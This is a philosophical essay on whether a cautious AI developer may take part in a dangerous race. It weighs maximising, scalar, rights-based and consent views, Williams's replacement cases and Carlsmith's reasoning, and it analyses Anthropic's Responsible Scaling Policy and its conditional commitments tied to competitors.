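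The argument is more striking when the amounts differ. Suppose an adviser has time to help only one of two countries, each running a project that endangers the whole world. In the first, the adviser could cut the risk of extinction from 1.1% to 0.9%, bringing the project under a 1% limit and saving an expected 16 million lives. In the second, the adviser could cut the risk from 15% to 10%, leaving the project far over the limit but saving an expected 400 million lives. An adviser who cares about consequences should go to the second country.

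Norcross concludes that consequentialists should stop classifying acts as right or wrong. On this view, called scalar consequentialism, acts are only better or worse than their alternatives, by larger or smaller amounts. Even the line between the best option and the second best has no special importance. People care who wins a race and give medals to the first three runners, but Norcross regards both cutoffs as conventions.

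Survival and extinction are different outcomes, and the line between them is not a convention. A scalar consequentialist can respect that line by treating extinction as enormously worse than survival. Norcross's argument counts instead against giving special moral importance to a particular probability of extinction, such as 1%.

Norcross replies to the objection that a theory without demands can't guide anyone by arguing that reasons can guide people without commanding them. If cauliflower is better for someone than pizza, they have a reason to eat the cauliflower, and a stronger one if the difference is large, without needing a duty to eat it. Norcross also allows that societies may do better if they teach people to think in terms of right and wrong. Norcross (2020) adds in *Morality by degrees* that sentences containing "right" can be true or false once the context supplies a standard.

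Other philosophers are not persuaded. *Degrees and Demands* accepts that moral reasons come in degrees but argues that morality also makes demands, and that these sometimes come in degrees too. *Is Norcross Right about Right* rejects the arguments against maximising and satisficing.

A developer that wants to do good can choose between options using only a ranking that shows how much better each one is than the others. A court or regulator also needs to know when to impose a penalty. Norcross could support a 1% limit for that purpose, as a rule that has good effects. But if a 0.5% limit had better effects, then on this view it should be adopted instead, and breaching either limit would not be wrong in any deeper sense.

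### What "good" leaves out

The philosopher and economist John Broome takes a similar view of the word "good". In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, Broome (1993) argues that anyone who knew which of every pair of things was better would know everything there is to know about goodness. Calling something good means that it is better than some standard of comparison, which is usually obvious from the context. For acts and events, the standard is usually what would have happened otherwise. For example, saying it was good that a friend remembered the corkscrew means that forgetting it would have been worse.

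Width has an absolute zero. "The Mississippi is wide" means that it is wider than a typical river, but "An electron has no width" doesn't just mean that nothing is narrower. Broome argues that goodness has no such zero. He applies this to Thomas Nagel's question of whether it is terrible to die at 82. Dying at 82 is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81. Broome thinks that once people have made all such comparisons, they have stated every significant fact, and there is nothing more to find out about whether dying at 82 is absolutely bad.

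If Broome is right, much of the disagreement about whether a careful AI company is "good" is about which comparison to make. In the invented case, an admirer calls the cautious developer's work good by comparing it with a race in which that developer takes no part, while a critic denies that it is good by comparing it with all the developers stopping together.

We then have to say what "good enough" means, such as good enough to be better than having no AI, or good enough for most people to agree to it. An absolute standard can still be independent of what other companies do. The probability of extinction has an absolute zero, as width does, but that zero doesn't determine which probability above it is acceptable. Anyone who chooses 1% therefore has to give a reason, and on Broome's view the reason can't be that risks below 1% are good in themselves.

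Broome's argument is only about goodness, though. "You may not do this to me" is a claim about what is permitted, not about which outcome is better, and it may hold even when the act would make the outcome better.

### Rights against risk

Hansson illustrates this with a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only available repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in a thousand chance of dying. The first option means 0.9 expected deaths and the second means ten, so a maximiser would send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

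A strict right not to be put at risk of death would make ordinary life impossible, even though it seems to follow naturally from a right not to be killed. It would forbid driving through a town, for example, because every driver slightly raises the risk of death for everyone who lives there.

The obvious remedy is a probability limit below which the right no longer applies. Hansson cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected that in traditional theories of rights, even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. Since such theories set no minimum size for a harm, they have no principled way to set a minimum probability either. A limit of one in a million might be sensible, but it would have to come from outside the theory.

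Hansson therefore assumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when that right can be overridden. He rejects the rule that total benefits must exceed total risks, because it lets some people endanger others for their own gain. Requiring the benefit to exceed the risk for each person exposed would again stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian usually gains nothing from a stranger's car journey.

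A better rule would allow a risk if the person exposed to it benefits from the whole system of risk-taking. For example, pedestrians may gain from a system in which everyone, including them, is allowed to drive. The exchange can also be indirect, as when someone lives near a factory whose products they never use but buys goods from a distant factory that pollutes someone else's air. But a system could meet this rule while leaving one class of workers with nearly all the dangerous jobs and making them only slightly better off than they would be outside society. So Hansson's final rule allows people to impose a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person at risk.

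Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, instead proposes that people have a right that others not expose them to risks of harm without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. A general ban on some risks would restrict people's freedom too much. A general permission for other risks would do too much damage to the wellbeing of those exposed, so anyone who imposes them needs a sufficient reason. Steigleder also uses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who uses another person's property to save a life infringes the owner's right but does not necessarily violate it.

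Building AI that might kill everyone is much harder to justify under these proposals than driving. Drivers put one another at risk and get similar benefits in return. A few AI companies put eight billion people at risk, and hardly any of them can impose a comparable risk on the companies. Many people would benefit if the technology went well, but the companies choose the level of risk, and their owners and staff receive an unusually large share of the gains.

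### Can people consent to the risk of extinction?

Whether someone may impose a risk on others normally depends heavily on consent. A surgeon may do things to a willing patient that would otherwise be assault. Häggström points out that the taxi driver in his example at least asks the passengers before trying to jump the bridge, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new OpenAI model might endanger.

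But no large project could go ahead if it needed every individual's consent. No one can opt out of extinction risk alone, so a single refusal would have to stop the project for everyone. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one in a billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that they all agreed would be about one in 3,000. That chance depends little on how dangerous the project is. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would have stopped the technological progress that created so much wealth.

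Hansson describes the same problem among neighbours. One could veto another's car, and the other could veto the first's coal fire in return, until they had "a society of stalemates". Vetoes don't help when every option carries some risk and everyone claims a right to avoid risks that others want to impose. Something weaker than a veto might work, but Hansson thinks calling it informed consent would be misleading if individuals could not opt out.

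Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this helps, because there is no single rule for choosing under risk that everybody would accept. People propose very different limits for AI, which supports his doubt.

Häggström thinks AI companies need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole, even though carmakers and power stations never got everyone's consent. One of his reasons is that AI would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if the companies succeeded safely. Consent would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. He also cited polls suggesting that a silent majority in the West wants to slow down, though polls do not amount to a collective decision.

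Even elections that met his conditions would not fully establish consent. Americans are about 4% of the people who would die, and American voters could not consent for the rest of the world. An international agreement would be better, although it would still bind many people who voted against it or had no vote. Voters would also need the option of not racing. If they could choose only between a careful race and a careless one, a large majority for the careful race would not show that they consented to racing.

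Collective consent could still supply a numerical limit, such as 1%, which neither a theory of rights nor Norcross's scale implies. If the public debated the matter and adopted that limit, developers would have a reason to respect it, even though 1% has no special moral importance. Speed limits work the same way. 50 kilometres an hour has no special moral importance either, but a driver who ignores the limit is still making a decision that belongs to everyone on the road.

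### The invented case under the four views

The four views give different results for the cautious developer. Its entry lowers the total risk of extinction from 20% to 15% if it is careful and raises it to 25% if it is careless, while a joint stop would lower it to 2%. The table assumes that only the chance of extinction matters and that satisficers use the public's 1% limit as their bar.

| View | The cautious developer acting alone | Governments that can stop all the developers |
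|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Only taking part carefully is right | Only the joint stop is right |
| Satisficing | Every option is wrong | Every option is wrong |
| Scalar | Taking part carefully is best, by 5 points | The joint stop is best, by 13 points |
| Rights-based | Staying out is permissible, and taking part carefully may not be | The joint stop is permissible, and allowing the race is hard to justify |

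No option open to the developer meets the 1% limit, but this doesn't matter to a maximiser, because the limit plays no part in the theory. On this view, a developer that takes part carefully has done everything morality requires, even at a 15% risk, and one that stays out to avoid complicity has acted wrongly. Many people will find this hard to accept, but staying out adds 5 percentage points of risk, which means 400 million more deaths in expectation, and that is a lot of deaths to accept in order to avoid complicity.

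A satisficer who relies only on the 1% limit condemns every option and so can't recommend any. Chappell's version avoids this because it requires the developer to take part carefully if that isn't too much to ask. A scalar consequentialist would also recommend taking part carefully, but wouldn't call it right or the other options wrong.

The rights-based verdict depends on how much of the 15% risk comes from the developer itself, which the case doesn't specify. Suppose its own systems add 3 percentage points of risk, while its influence on the other developers removes 8. A strict right against risk forbids it to take part, and so does a rule that no company may impose more than 1%. The total risk exceeds 1% whatever the developer does, but the developer imposes none if it stays out. On a rights-based view, it therefore always has a permissible option, even though staying out leaves everyone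 in more danger.

The developer can reply that it harms nobody's prospects, since each person gains 8 points of protection in exchange for 3 points of danger. This reply is strong because it meets even the demand that the person at risk should get the greater benefit, which Hansson thought too strict for ordinary life. In Steigleder's terms, the developer might have a sufficient reason, and so infringe people's rights without violating them.

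But the reply takes the 20% race as given. Hansson's final rule applies to the whole system of risk-taking, and a race with a 15% risk doesn't benefit the people exposed to it if stopping, with a 2% risk, is possible. The developer also relies on its own estimates of the 3 points of risk it adds and the 8 it removes. Its systems certainly add some danger, but it can only hope to make its rivals safer. If its influence on them removed only 2 points, its entry would make everyone less safe.

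Maximisers have a further reason not to approve of the developer too quickly. The case gives it only three options, but a real company has many more. It could take part carefully and also use its money and reputation to campaign for a joint stop. If that brought the risk down to 14%, merely taking part carefully would be wrong, even though it would still be better than staying out.

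## Does being better than the likely replacement justify taking part?

The cautious developer's best defence is that the race will happen anyway and will be more dangerous if that developer stays out. Philosophers often discuss this defence through an example from Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Williams imagined George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and can't find a job. An older chemist offers to get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such research. The older man replies that the work will continue without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older man is making the offer partly because the young chemist's zeal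 alarms him.

A utilitarian would say George should take the job. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, but he was more interested in how utilitarians reach it. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. So it doesn't matter to them that the other chemist would be the one doing the faster research. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. If George has built his life around certain convictions, Williams thought it absurd to demand that he set them aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce the best overall outcome. He called such a demand an attack on a person's integrity, meaning the unity between their convictions and actions.

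Williams thought that "someone else will do worse" can be a good reason. In his second example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should shoot.

Utilitarians reply that George's refusal is self-indulgent, because it does nothing for the people whom the weapons may kill. Williams answered that this treats George's conviction as an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against other feelings, and that only someone who is already a utilitarian would see it that way. Elizabeth Ashford later defended utilitarianism by arguing that any plausible moral theory will require people to set aside their commitments in an emergency. Her reply is strong where extinction is concerned.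 If refusing to take part really leads to as many deaths as it does in the invented case, it is hard to see how one person's integrity could outweigh them.

But George has a stronger case for taking part than an AI company does, for two reasons. He would fill an existing post and so keep the keener chemist out. A new company usually keeps nobody out and gives the others one more competitor. George would also do good by working slowly, whereas a company that wants to influence the frontier has to work about as fast as its rivals. Williams himself warned that such examples arbitrarily restrict the options and leave out how the person got into the situation, and both omissions matter a great deal for AI.

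### Murdering gently

A puzzle that James Forrester published in 1984 helps show how much the advice "If dangerous AI is built, build it carefully" permits. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) sets it out as follows. Smith ought not to murder Jones. But a violent murder is worse than a gentle one, so if Smith murders Jones, Smith ought to do it gently. Suppose that Smith does murder Jones. It seems to follow that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, and a standard rule in the logic of obligation holds that anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it entails. Smith therefore ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first premise.

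Philosophers disagree about which step to reject. Forrester suspected the rule about entailment. Joaquin thinks the puzzle is badly formulated. Duties, on this view, concern instructions to people rather than facts about them, so the fact that every gentle murder is a murder can't produce an instruction to murder. In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), Theron Pummer treats the duty to murder gently as guidance for someone who isn't going to do what they ought. Such guidance never becomes a plain duty to murder gently, however determined Smith is.

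The advice about AI works the same way. It gives a company that is going to build dangerous AI a good reason to install safeguards, and it gives a government that can't stop the company a good reason to require them. But it doesn't give the company permission to build, so a company could follow the advice perfectly and still be wrong to build the AI.

A defender of the company can fairly reply that Jones lives if Smith refrains, whereas the danger from AI remains if one company refrains. The phrase "is built" obscures this difference because it doesn't specify who builds the AI. "If we build it, we should build it carefully" is the gentle murderer's rule, and it can't justify building. "If others will build it whatever we do, we should take part and make it safer" is closer to Jim's choice and could justify building. But that depends on whether others will build it anyway and whether taking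 part would reduce the danger they create, and a company that offers the first sentence as its defence has not yet argued for either claim.

### Is half a good deed worse than none?

Some critics think that a company may stay out of the race, but that if it takes part, it must do far more for safety than any company now does. This seems to imply that a company unwilling to do that much should stay out. Pummer recounts a similar problem that the philosopher Joe Horton raised in 2017. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, save one child by losing both your arms, or save both children by making the same sacrifice. Because the sacrifice is so large, you may do nothing. But it would be wrong to save only one, since saving the second would require no further sacrifice. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, it seems you ought to do the permissible one. So you ought to let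 both children die rather than save one, which is a terrible conclusion.

Horton argues that anyone willing to give up their arms to save one child ought to save both, and that if they aren't going to save both, they ought to save one. Pummer objects that this can require more of a willing person than of someone who would never consider the sacrifice. He prefers to reject the inference from "permissible" and "wrong" to "ought". On his view, saving only one child is wrong because you could have saved both with the same sacrifice, but if you aren't going to save both, you may still save one.

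On either solution, a critic can say that a company's safety work is wrongly half-hearted without wishing the company did none. This removes one reason to suspect that demanding critics would prefer reckless companies to careful ones. It doesn't justify joining the race, though. Saving one child endangers nobody, but in the version of the invented case above where the careful developer's own systems add 3 points of risk, the developer resembles a rescuer who saves one child by a method that might kill other people. A partial rescue of that kind is better than none only if it does less harm than good.

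### Whose wrongdoing counts as fixed?

The replacement argument assumes that rivals will behave badly. Philosophers have mainly debated a related question, whether people may take their own future bad behaviour as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates the debate with Professor Procrastinate, whom a student asks to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but writes nothing, the student will get no job. After agreeing, the professor could write the comments but would not.

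Possibilists say that the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts the professor can perform. Actualists say that the professor ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if the professor agreed. Jackson and Pargetter (1986) defended the actualist side in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as judging options by "what agents would do were they to adopt them".

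A careful AI company can be in the professor's position. Suppose its founders plan to reach the frontier, learn what the danger looks like, and stop if the next step is too risky. With invented figures:

| What the company does | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Enters, and stops when it should | 10% |
| Stays out | 20% |
| Enters, and doesn't stop | 25% |

A possibilist would tell the founders to enter, even if they are certain to break their plan. An actualist's advice depends on whether the company would actually stop. If the probability that it would stop is s, entering carries a risk of (25 − 15s)%, which is below 20% only if s is more than one third. Actualism is unattractive in one way, because it lets people escape a duty by being the sort of people who would not carry it out. But donors, recruits and governments deciding whether to support the founders should clearly reason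 as actualists, because the company's ability to stop does not reduce the risk of extinction unless the company would use it.

Rivals are different because no company controls them. Taking their behavior into account is reasonable rather than an excuse, just as a driver should allow for a drunk driver ahead. But AI developers react to one another. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, shows why this matters in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes.

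Rushing lowers the risk by 10 points if the rival is going to rush too, but raises it by 40 if the rival is going to wait. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter does best by joining the hunt if the others join, but is better off hunting alone if they don't. A country that cared only about survival, and was sure to win any race it entered, should rush only if it thought the rival was more than 80% likely to rush. At 80%, the risk from waiting is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%, the same as from rushing.

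So "they will do it anyway" needs to be quite a confident prediction, at least with these figures. It can also be self-fulfilling, as Carlsmith points out, because a country that treats its rival as certain to rush gives the rival a reason to rush. He thinks the real situation may be less hopeful. Some developers don't believe in the danger and would race whatever anyone else did. A company can justifiably treat those developers' racing as fixed.

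### Emergencies of one's own making

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner criticised a similar argument about the climate in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, for instance by reflecting sunlight back into space. Its supporters often agree that cutting emissions would be better. But they see governments failing to do so, and fear that people will one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Geoengineering might then be the lesser evil, so they want scientists to start researching it now.

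Gardiner mainly objects that this argument treats the emergency as something that simply happens to people. The countries that would pay for the research are also producing the emissions, and they could still cut them. Preparing for the emergency can become an excuse for continuing to cause it. Asking only which evil is smaller also leaves out what people owe to those they have put in danger.

Gardiner's criticism moves the baseline back in time. Geoengineering may look like a rescue if the comparison starts on the day of the emergency, but if it starts today, high emissions combined with geoengineering are much worse than a cut in emissions. This doesn't prove that the research is wrong, because people who cause an emergency should still respond to it, and geoengineering would still be the lesser evil if the emergency arrived.

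Critics of Anthropic say the same about the AI race. Before founding the company in 2021, Dario Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand specialised chips at once, when a few dozen counted as a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should get ahead as fast as possible but hold back the release to leave time for safety. GPT-3 then drew the attention of researchers at Google, Meta and the big Chinese companies, although most of their managers spent heavily only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

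Hao concludes that no other company or investor would have paid for growth on this scale so early. A critic of Anthropic who draws on her account guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. If so, "someone else would soon have done it" was a poor excuse in 2019, and people who later founded a company to make the race safer had helped to start it. The guess is hard to check, since Google had invented the underlying method and might have moved sooner than its managers intended. Even if it is right, the replacement argument was stronger by 2021, when anyone could see what GPT-3 could do, and this was partly because of the earlier work of the people making the argument.

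### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith's support for the argument is especially informative because he concedes nearly everything the critics say about the danger. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's whole future at a "double-digit" percentage. He thinks Anthropic itself might cause the catastrophe, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also says that no one, including Anthropic, has a plan that would reduce the risk of building superintelligence to what "a prudent and coordinated civilization would accept".

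Carlsmith applies an absolute standard here, and every company fails it. He adds that cures, wealth and the other direct benefits of AI don't currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence rest on the possibility that somebody else will build it instead.

Carlsmith's case for Anthropic therefore rests on comparing the world with the company to the world without it. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models and share its findings, publish demonstrations of frightening behaviour, set an example of good practice, and argue for regulation with an insider's authority. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the good they do outweighs the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race. Much like Alexander, he feels worse about the present industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he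 is less sure than he would like to be, and he is sceptical of any scenario in which Anthropic does the right thing even though it cripples its business. He also notes that the comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

Without Anthropic, some of its safety researchers might have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and others in government or at nonprofits, where they could have criticised the companies freely. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, and that this is one reason the company might do more harm than good.

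Carlsmith doesn't think the choice of employer depends entirely on whether the company is good for the world. By default, joining an organisation strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful. But an employee can work against its general direction from inside. Carlsmith knows safety researchers at companies he considers much worse than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. The distinction is sound because an employee, like George, often fills a post that would exist anyway, and if the post is in safety research, the likely replacement may be someone who worries less. Founding a company is much harder to defend in this way, because the founder isn't filling an existing post.

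One reader found it incredible that Carlsmith had written "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and then reached the opposite conclusion. The reader also thought he had ignored the obvious alternative of working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker. Carlsmith does discuss the view that people should concentrate on restraining AI, and replies that a pause only buys time for safety research that somebody has to do. He also thinks people inside companies can promote restraint. But he declined to explain how he had weighed his own other options, so the reader's objection is still open, because a person can be better than their replacement at one job and still be more useful in another.

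The people making this comparison may also have a stake in the result. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in the company when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and to reconsider later. An employee who had held shares for longer said they hardly affected his judgement, and that he worried more about the influence of friends, status and a stable job. Someone else replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The defence of Anthropic rests on estimates nobody can check, so it is a serious weakness that so many of the people best placed to make them would lose money or friends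 if they concluded against the company.

### Better than average, and still harmful

On LessWrong, someone asked readers to rate AI companies by the effect of each dollar they spend, with the worst company at −100. One commenter gave an average company −100 and Anthropic −75. The commenter thought a superintelligence controlled by Anthropic would be a bit less likely to kill everyone, but that Anthropic still made things worse overall by adding competition. By this rating, Anthropic is better than an average company, but its spending still does harm.

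The commenter apparently meant these figures as total effects. If so, they rule out a defence of Anthropic's spending, because −75 is worse than the zero of not spending the money. But if the figures are the direct harm each dollar does, before counting how other companies respond, the result depends on how much of the others' spending Anthropic replaces.

| For each dollar Anthropic spends | Net effect |
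|---|---|
| Other companies spend a dollar less | +25 |
| They spend 75 cents less | 0 |
| They spend 50 cents less | −25 |
| They spend the same as before | −75 |
| They spend 25 cents more | −100 |

The first row is George's case, in which the careful person takes the place of the careless one. To do no net harm, Anthropic would need to replace at least 75 cents of other companies' spending with each dollar it spends, which seems a lot to expect in a race where companies spend more to keep up with one another. If others instead spend 25 cents more for each dollar Anthropic spends, Anthropic is no better than an average company, even though its own spending is a quarter less harmful.

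The numbers are hardly evidence. Their author was uncertain enough to see a substantial chance that Anthropic is the worst company of all, because its safety work may create a false sense of security that prevents good regulation. But the same arithmetic works with anyone's estimates. If a defender thinks Anthropic's direct effect is positive, say +20 per dollar, then it would do good even if it replaced no other company. It would do harm overall only if it provoked others to spend more than 20 cents extra for each dollar it spent.

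### A sound defence can leave a terrible risk

Suppose the comparison does favour the careful company. One critic of the industry imagines someone who believes that everyone has a 50% chance of dying if Anthropic builds superintelligence, and a 75% chance if xAI or Meta does. If one of them is bound to build it, this person should want Anthropic to get there first. The argument is good, but even the better option leaves everyone on Earth with a 50% chance of dying.

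The critic didn't know anybody who held that view. Everyone they knew of who wanted to race seemed to put the risk at about 25% or less. This is odd, because the replacement argument works as well for a risk of 50% against 75% as for 1% against 1.5%. If hardly anyone accepts it at the higher figures, the people who do accept it probably also rely on the total risk being tolerable, which they need to defend separately. Carlsmith is a partial exception, since he regards the risk as intolerable and joined anyway.

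The difference between marginal and absolute risk matters for what a company tells the public. "We make a dangerous race somewhat safer" is a claim about marginal risk, but someone may hear it as "This is safe enough," a claim about absolute risk that the company never made and may not believe. The difference also matters for what the company should do next, because anyone who takes part only to avoid something worse should look for a way to make taking part unnecessary. Carlsmith draws this conclusion and says Anthropic should be ready to support efforts to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

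### The facts that would decide it

Whether a careful company is replaceable must be judged separately for each decision. The founders in 2021 had to ask whether another company would otherwise have taken the same customers, investors and engineers. Carlsmith had to ask who would otherwise have worked on Claude's behaviour. Anthropic today has to ask what would happen to its staff, chips and models if it closed. If a less careful company hired the staff and bought the chips and models, closing might achieve very little, even if founding the company had been a mistake.

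Outsiders can partly judge a company's effect on the pace of the race by whether it releases stronger models before its rivals, publishes methods they can copy, or attracts money that would not otherwise have gone into AI. Carlsmith credits Anthropic with having once made sacrifices to avoid advancing the frontier, but says that committing not to advance it would conflict with the company's current policy. He also accepts that its researchers helped to speed up AI in the past. Faster progress leads to more deaths only if people would have used the extra time well, and Alexander and MIRI disagree about whether they would.

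The number of competitors can also affect how careful each one is. In a debate about whether it would be safer for OpenAI to take over Anthropic, one participant argued that a company has more reason to invest in safety in a race of two than in a race of three. If the companies are evenly matched, going from three to two raises each one's chance of winning from a third to a half, so each is one and a half times as likely to be the one whose safeguards matter. Two companies can also reach an agreement more easily than three. The participant who posed the question still thought a takeover would be worse, because they trusted OpenAI's leaders less and other companies would keep the race going. They thought founding Anthropic had been a good choice and founding OpenAI a bad one.

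Another participant said such comparisons treat the race as a one-move game. Removing one company might change little by itself, but it could be the first of several steps that end the race. The comparisons can also leave out a point in Anthropic's favour, which is that a respected company could later help bring about a halt. Evidence of Anthropic's effect on its rivals would include safeguards they adopted because Anthropic had them and releases they hurried because Anthropic was ahead. Its effect on governments' willingness to regulate should also be counted.

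The hardest fact to establish is whether the companies could have coordinated, because they rarely try to. An interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky what level of capability would lead Anthropic to halt development and call on other companies to do the same. Karnofsky, as quoted by a participant in the LessWrong discussion, spoke only for himself and described what he would do if he ran an AI company. He said no level of capability would settle the question. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he merely suspected this, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, and whether the world would take the warning seriously or laugh and carry on racing.

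One company can reasonably wait for evidence that the others would follow before it slows down, but it is dangerous for all of them to wait, because then none produces that evidence. A public statement can help and is easy to make. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a priority. Expressing this hope is much easier than slowing down, and it doesn't bind other companies. But a company that justifies its part in the race by pointing to reckless rivals has to take such statements seriously, and the obvious test of their sincerity is to offer terms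 for a mutual slowdown.

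## May a developer weaken its safeguards because its competitors' are weaker?

A company that joins the race because its rivals are reckless will eventually face a similar question about its own safeguards, which take money and time. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the company may wonder whether its own still protect anyone. The argument for relaxing them, that the total risk would be about the same either way, is another counterfactual comparison.

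Several frontier developers have written this argument into their safety frameworks, the published rules for which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the longest record. It began in 2023 as a promise about the company's own absolute risk. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

### From a fixed bar to a conditional one

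In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The company described this as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels", as quoted by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London.

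At first, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an earlier GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), gives the example of "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI could help to prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

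In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It now applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because the added risk from its models "would be small". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. The promise to pause remained, but it now depended much more on what rivals did.

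Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In version 3.0, it dropped the implied promise to pause and separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

Williams and Freund point out that this reversed Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements for future models and could relax them if rivals were lax. It now starts with looser requirements and will tighten them if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows how careful a rival is, because the looser requirements now stay in force where the strict ones would have before.

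### What depends on rivals now

An appendix to version 3.4 contains three commitments related to competitors. The first two apply to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable".

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
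| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic will call its models highly capable if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the usual rate of AI progress and there are signs of further acceleration. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

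The two promises to delay don't cover a close race in which one rival is careless or merely secretive, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and could not show that all its competitors have strong safeguards. Yet a race against careless rivals is the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But rivals and governments can't rely on Anthropic's freedom to pause as they could on a promise to do so.

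Other commitments don't depend on rivals. Anthropic will maintain or improve its current protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report, which must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total. This improves on a marginal-risk clause alone, because the public sees both the absolute and the marginal risk and can't easily mistake one for the other.

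If Anthropic finds that the industry's risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the small-share argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

Anthropic defines this kind of argument as one that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because Anthropic does not treat all the risk from its rivals as fixed when it explains why it should stay in the race. It hopes to change their behaviour by example and advocacy. It would be inconsistent to treat all that risk as fixed when deciding how careful to be.

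### Why Anthropic changed the policy

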